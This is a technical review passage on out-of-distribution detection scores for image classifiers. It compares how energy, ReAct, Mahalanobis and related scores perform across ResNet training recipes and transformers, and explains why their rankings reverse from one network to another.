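Müller and Hein ran 16 scores on 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, most of them transformers and modern convolutional networks, using OpenOOD's five ImageNet OOD sets. Four of the classifiers are ResNets. Three use torchvision's newer weights, and the fourth is a ResNet-50 with contrastive training. The table gives the average FPR95. The last two rows come from a separate test with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and six OOD sets.

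| Network (accuracy) | MSP | Energy | ReAct | ASH | kNN | ViM | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (80.9%) | 72.0% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 80.3% | 67.8% | 53.1% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive (78.7%) | 54.0% | 47.3% | 42.1% | 40.6% | 47.0% | 72.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-101 (81.9%) | 67.7% | 82.8% | 99.6% | 80.2% | 53.6% | 50.5% | 45.9% | 43.5% |
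| ResNet-152 (82.3%) | 66.4% | 82.1% | 99.5% | 80.0% | 52.0% | 49.7% | 44.4% | 38.3% |
| Average of all 44 | 52.7% | 53.0% | 51.0% | 90.7% | 48.9% | 41.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 79.0% | 76.6% | 79.6% | 79.5% | 72.9% |
| Average of eight CIFAR-100 networks | 62.1% | 55.6% | 55.5% | 85.4% | 50.9% | 51.3% | 52.5% | 44.1% |

The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but the scores rank in nearly opposite order on them. On the ordinary one, the Mahalanobis score was the best of all 16, while energy accepted 95.9% of the OOD images, slightly more than the 95% a random score would accept. On the contrastive one, energy accepted 47.3% and the Mahalanobis score 95.5%. The AUROCs follow the same pattern, with energy at 52.6% on the ordinary network and 87.7% on the contrastive one, and the Mahalanobis score at 86.5% and 52.9%.

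Such a reversal can also happen without contrastive training. On the same five OOD sets, Zhang and colleagues had measured energy AUROCs of 75.9% (near) and 89.5% (far) with torchvision's older ResNet-50 weights. ReAct also did well on those weights, but its AUROC was 27.6% on the newer ones, so it usually ranked an OOD image as more familiar than an ID image.

A score's average performance over many networks can also be a poor predictor of its performance on any one of them. ASH had the worst average of the 16 scores but performed best on the contrastive ResNet-50. Mahalanobis++, which computes the distance from features scaled to length 1, is the safest choice in this table. It performed best on 30 of the 44 networks and was within four points of the best on every ImageNet ResNet.

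The ordinary ResNet-50's average rose slightly after normalisation because two opposite effects nearly cancelled. Normalisation lowered the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD images but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD images. On the ResNet-101, FPR95 fell from 73.1% to 58.7% on near-OOD images and rose from 27.7% to 33.4% on far-OOD images. The length of h apparently helps these networks detect images that look very different from the training data.

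The choice of score mattered much less on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, where all eight scores in the table were between 73% and 81%. NNGuide, which multiplies energy by similarity to training images, did better at 68.2%, but its AUROC of 81.1% was slightly below Mahalanobis++'s 81.7%.

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of score. With EVA-02, a large pre-trained transformer with 90.1% accuracy, even the MSP accepted only 27.0% of the OOD images, fewer than any of the 16 scores did on any ResNet. EVA-02 had one advantage, though, because its pre-training data included the larger ImageNet collection, from which the SSB-hard classes come, and so contained some of the supposedly unknown objects.

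### Fifty-six ways to train a ResNet-50

The 44 classifiers differ in architecture, size, training data and training recipe. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) isolates the effect of the recipe by comparing 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet. Some were trained adversarially, on images altered to fool the network. Others used contrastive or self-supervised training, various kinds of data augmentation, or recipes designed for high accuracy.

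They ran 21 detectors on eight OOD sets: OpenOOD's five, two of simple greyscale pictures (handwritten digits and clothing), and one of synthetic images. They retuned the adjustable detectors for each network on validation images, so a poor result is less likely to come from settings chosen for another training recipe.

Averaged over the detectors, more accurate classifiers tended to be better at detecting OOD images only up to 76.2% accuracy, the level reached by the original ResNet-50 recipe. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it.

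The rise is better established than the fall. A correlation of −0.08 is close to zero, although Krumpl and colleagues report it as highly significant. They also report a correlation of 0.04 over all the networks as highly significant, but with 56 independent observations it would be indistinguishable from zero. They evidently counted each of the 9,408 combinations of network, detector and OOD set as a separate observation. The rise comes mostly from the adversarially trained networks, so it may reflect that kind of training more than accuracy in general.

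Individual recipes show more clearly that accuracy is a poor guide:

| Recipe | Accuracy | Mean detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial recipe with no alteration of the images | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| A1h, a high-accuracy recipe | 80.2% | 75.7% |

AugMix and MixUp gave the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differed by more than five points. AugMix leaves the label unchanged, whereas MixUp blends two different images and their labels. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels accordingly.

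However, the mean over detectors doesn't show how well the best detector for each network performs. Fourteen of the 21 detectors use the output layer, so a training recipe that mainly harms the logits lowers the mean even if a detector based on feature distances still works well.

### How accuracy enters the MSP

Krumpl and colleagues also tested whether detectors only separate correct predictions from everything else, by comparing OOD images separately with correctly classified and misclassified ID images. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the networks. GRAM is the multi-layer detector based on Gram matrices.

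| Detector | Correct ID vs OOD | Incorrect ID vs OOD | Correct vs incorrect ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| kNN | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

The MSP's overall AUROC is a weighted average of its first two figures, with the network's accuracy as the weight. With these figures, raising accuracy from 76% to 80% would raise the MSP's AUROC from about 85.2% to 86.1%. A change in how the recipe shapes the logits can easily outweigh this direct benefit of about one point, and GRAM gets no direct benefit from higher accuracy.

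### Networks and detectors in combination

Krumpl and colleagues attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the kind of OOD set and 21% to the interaction between network and detector, far more than to either the network or the detector alone. When they left out the near-OOD sets, on which nearly every detector struggles, the interaction's share rose to 33%.

An interaction means that the effect of changing the detector depends on the network. The two ResNet-50s tested by Müller and Hein are an almost pure example:

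| AUROC | Energy | Mahalanobis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 52.6% | 86.5% | 69.6% |
| Contrastive ResNet-50 | 87.7% | 52.9% | 70.3% |
| Average | 70.2% | 69.7% | |

The averages suggest that neither the network nor the detector matters, yet the right combination is about 35 points better than the wrong one.

SCALE had the best mean rank over the 56 ResNet-50s (5.2 out of 21), followed by GRAM (6.5). SCALE and ReAct did very well with the original training recipe and much worse with some others, probably because their developers tested them mainly on networks trained with the original. GRAM and fDBD were steadier, losing about two points on average relative to the original recipe.

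SCALE's first place depends on which networks are in the sample. Many of the 56 use the original recipe with a change in augmentation or a very weak form of adversarial training, and SCALE does well under these conditions. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark drawn from ImageNet's own validation images, produced nearly the opposite ranking. The paper reports that on every network tested, a score from the Mahalanobis family was the best of 21 detectors or within 2.3 points of the best, and that methods that reshape activations or weights were the weakest group. But even the best combination of detector and network had an FPR95 of 64.4%, so every detector missed most of the OOD images.

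GRAM's second place also warrants some caution. The Gram-matrix method did poorly in OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 test, and Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation that is closer to the original. They also included digits, clothing and synthetic images, which differ from photographs in the low-level properties that early layers detect.

### Why a new recipe can reverse the ranking

Each score relies on a property of the features or logits that training may not produce. The energy score, for example, relies on ordinary cross-entropy training to keep raising the correct logit of in-distribution images above the others.

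Label smoothing, which torchvision's newer recipe uses, removes much of this pressure. Suppose that the training label gives 90% to the correct class and divides the other 10% equally among 999 classes. The loss is lowest when the correct logit leads each of the others by

log(0.9 / (0.1/999)) ≈ 9.1

and a larger lead increases the loss. The many small logits can then affect energy considerably. For example, suppose that an ID image has one logit of 9.1 and 999 logits of 0, while an OOD image has one logit of 7 and 999 logits of 2.3:

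| Image | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.90 | 9.1 | 9.21 |
| OOD | 0.10 | 7.0 | 9.31 |

The MSP and maximum logit rank the images correctly, but energy does not. This fits the order of the measured AUROCs on the ordinary ResNet-50, which were 77.5% for the MSP, 73.3% for the maximum logit and 52.6% for energy. The match doesn't establish that label smoothing was the cause, because the newer recipe also changed many other things.

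ReAct relies on OOD images having more extreme features. Krumpl and colleagues found that MixUp, CutMix and torchvision's newer recipe made the features sparser, compressed them and narrowed the range of the maximum logits. If, after such training, an ID image has one strong feature of 6 and an OOD image has three features of 1.5, all supporting the predicted class, their logits are 6 and 4.5. Limiting every feature to 2 lowers the ID image's logit to 2 and leaves the OOD image's at 4.5, which reverses a correct ranking. Such a reversal could explain ReAct's AUROC of 27.6%, but the limit may also have contributed, because Müller and Hein used a recommended value instead of tuning it for this network.

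The plain Mahalanobis score relies on feature lengths varying little. Contrastive training compares normalised vectors, so its loss does not directly limit the length of h. Dividing each feature vector by its length lowered FPR95 from 95.5% to 44.5% on the contrastive ResNet-50, without retraining. The same change lowered FPR95 on all four contrastively trained CIFAR networks that Müller and Hein tested, for example from 81.8% to 18.6% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. The feature directions therefore already contained useful evidence for detection, but variation in length obscured it.

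A change in fine-tuning alone can reverse which of two detection scores performs better. Two ViT-B/16 transformers started from the same pre-trained weights but used different learning rates and augmentation during fine-tuning. With the first, the Mahalanobis score had an average FPR95 of 25.7% and kNN had 54.3%. With the second, which was slightly more accurate, the Mahalanobis score had 54.2% and kNN had 47.5%.

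### Rankings as the OOD images become more distant

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier asked whether such reversals are predictable. They tested 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network without shortcuts, and on fine-tuned vision transformers. The ID sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and Tiny ImageNet. They trained VGG-13 with three methods and ran each setting five times from different random starts. They set ResNet-18s aside for a later test.

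They sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID images in CLIP's feature space. The main measure was a variant of the area under the risk–coverage curve that divides the number of errors by all images instead of only the accepted ones. If four predictions, sorted from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, the variant gives 12.5% and the standard area gives 14.6%. For OOD detection, they included only correctly classified ID images, so flagging misclassified ones could not improve a score's result.

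They then compared the scores by rank:

1. Rank the 22 scores in each test, and use a Friedman test to check whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.
2. If they do, compare every pair of scores with Conover's test.
3. Find the groups in which no pair differs significantly, and keep those that include the score with the best average rank.

Suppose that scores A, B and C have average ranks of 3.0, 4.1 and 5.3, and that a difference must exceed 1.5 to be significant. A is significantly better than C, but B does not differ significantly from either. B is in the top group with A because the test found no clear difference between them, which does not show that they are equally good.

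On VGG-13, scores based on the softmax probabilities were best at detecting ordinary mistakes. For near-OOD images, energy and the maximum logit appeared most often in the top groups. For mid-OOD images, the most frequent were energy, fDBD and CTM, which uses the cosine between h and a class mean. For far-OOD images, they were CTM, fDBD and NNGuide. As the OOD images became more distant, the best scores relied less on the network's outputs and more on the geometry of the features.

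This pattern may arise because a near-OOD image can share many features with a known class, so a small gap between its highest logit and the others could distinguish it. The features of a far-OOD image are more likely to point in an unusual direction, which the logits only partly reflect.

The fine-tuned transformers didn't follow this progression. Scores that measure how much of h lies outside the main directions of the training data appeared in the top groups at every distance. These networks also had much less neural collapse. The mismatch between their class means and the head's weights ranged from 0.85 to 1.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13.

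Here too, the top-ranked scores depended on the training method, even within one architecture. For far-OOD images on VGG-13, CTM and fDBD dominated the top groups, but the plain Mahalanobis score joined some of them when the network was trained with Deep Gamblers, a loss that lets it abstain.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried projecting h onto its main directions before scoring. On the convolutional networks, this improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons, and it improved CTM, fDBD and NNGuide in 70% to 80%. The discarded directions therefore mostly added noise, whereas in Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 network such directions made the house numbers detectable. Even with the projection, the Mahalanobis score didn't enter any top group.

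### Predicting good scores from neural collapse

Neural collapse can be measured from the training features and the head, without any OOD images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight such measurements, including the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, how evenly the class means and the rows of W are spaced, and how closely the means align with the rows.

They first checked whether networks with similar measurements also rank the scores similarly. For every pair of networks, they computed the difference in measurements and the difference in rankings, then correlated the two. The correlations were 0.62, 0.63 and 0.37 for the three ways of training VGG-13 and 0.70 for the transformers. Shuffling the networks rarely produced correlations this high. The association weakened but remained after they controlled for performance on in-distribution images.

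For each score, they then fitted a small model that predicts from the eight measurements whether the score belongs to the top group. They fitted these models on VGG-13 and applied them unchanged to the ResNet-18s. This produced a shortlist of about eight of the 22 scores for each ResNet-18.

Regret measures how much worse the best score on the shortlist is than the best of all 22, so it is zero when the shortlist includes the best one. The table compares the prediction with CTM, the strongest single score, and with random shortlists of the same size.

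| OOD images | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist | Always CTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

The predicted shortlists cut regret by 36% for near- and mid-OOD images and 65% for far-OOD ones compared with random shortlists. The reduction was 55% to 80% compared with always using CTM, but that overstates how useful the prediction is, because the best of about eight scores is compared with a single score. Random shortlists have the same advantage as the predicted ones. The measurements clearly contain some useful information, but someone without OOD images still has to choose one score from the shortlist, and regret is calculated as if they choose the best one.

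The prediction also worked only between closely related networks. Random shortlists did about as well on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers. The prediction failed on far-OOD images for networks with self-supervised features. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that changing the degree of collapse would change which scores work. Testing that would require training networks with controlled degrees of collapse and comparing all the scores on each.

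### What to measure before choosing a score

Because the training recipe matters so much, the first thing to check is which weights the network uses. "ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet" is too vague a description for choosing between energy and the Mahalanobis score. For a network trained with the original recipe, Krumpl and colleagues consider the top-ranked methods on established benchmarks a reasonable choice. For a heavily regularised network, they recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as kNN, relative Mahalanobis or GRAM, or a test on the network itself.

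Several checks need only ID images, including comparing the lengths of the training features within and between classes, and comparing the variance of each class with the shared variance. For two ViT-B/16 transformers, the average squared deviation of the class variances was 0.05 in the model where the plain Mahalanobis score worked well and 0.14 in the model where it worked badly. A large deviation is a good reason to try normalised features.

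Another check is to count the classes that the falsely rejected ID images come from. With 50 test images per class and a 5% rejection rate, random rejection would give about 920 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at least one rejected image. A much lower count means that the detector systematically rejects images from some ID classes more often than others. On the SwinV2-B transformer, Müller and Hein found rejected images from 634 classes with the plain Mahalanobis score and 728 with Mahalanobis++.

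Plain-coloured images and random noise are just as easy to obtain. On the contrastive ResNet-50, the plain Mahalanobis score accepted more than 10% of the images in each of 17 synthetic categories, while Mahalanobis++ stayed at or below 10% in every category. Testing on these images would have revealed the plain score's problem before any test on photographs. Passing these tests is less informative, because the plain score passed all 17 on the ordinary ResNet-50 but still accepted 75.5% of near-OOD photographs.

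None of these measurements replaces a test on OOD images like those expected in use. Even a small set of such images can reveal a failure as large as that of the energy score on the newer ResNet-50 weights. The set should include both images similar to the training data and images clearly different from it, with separate results for each, because a change such as normalisation can improve detection of one kind and worsen detection of the other. If the same images are also used to choose the score or its settings, a fresh set is needed to estimate how well the final detector works.
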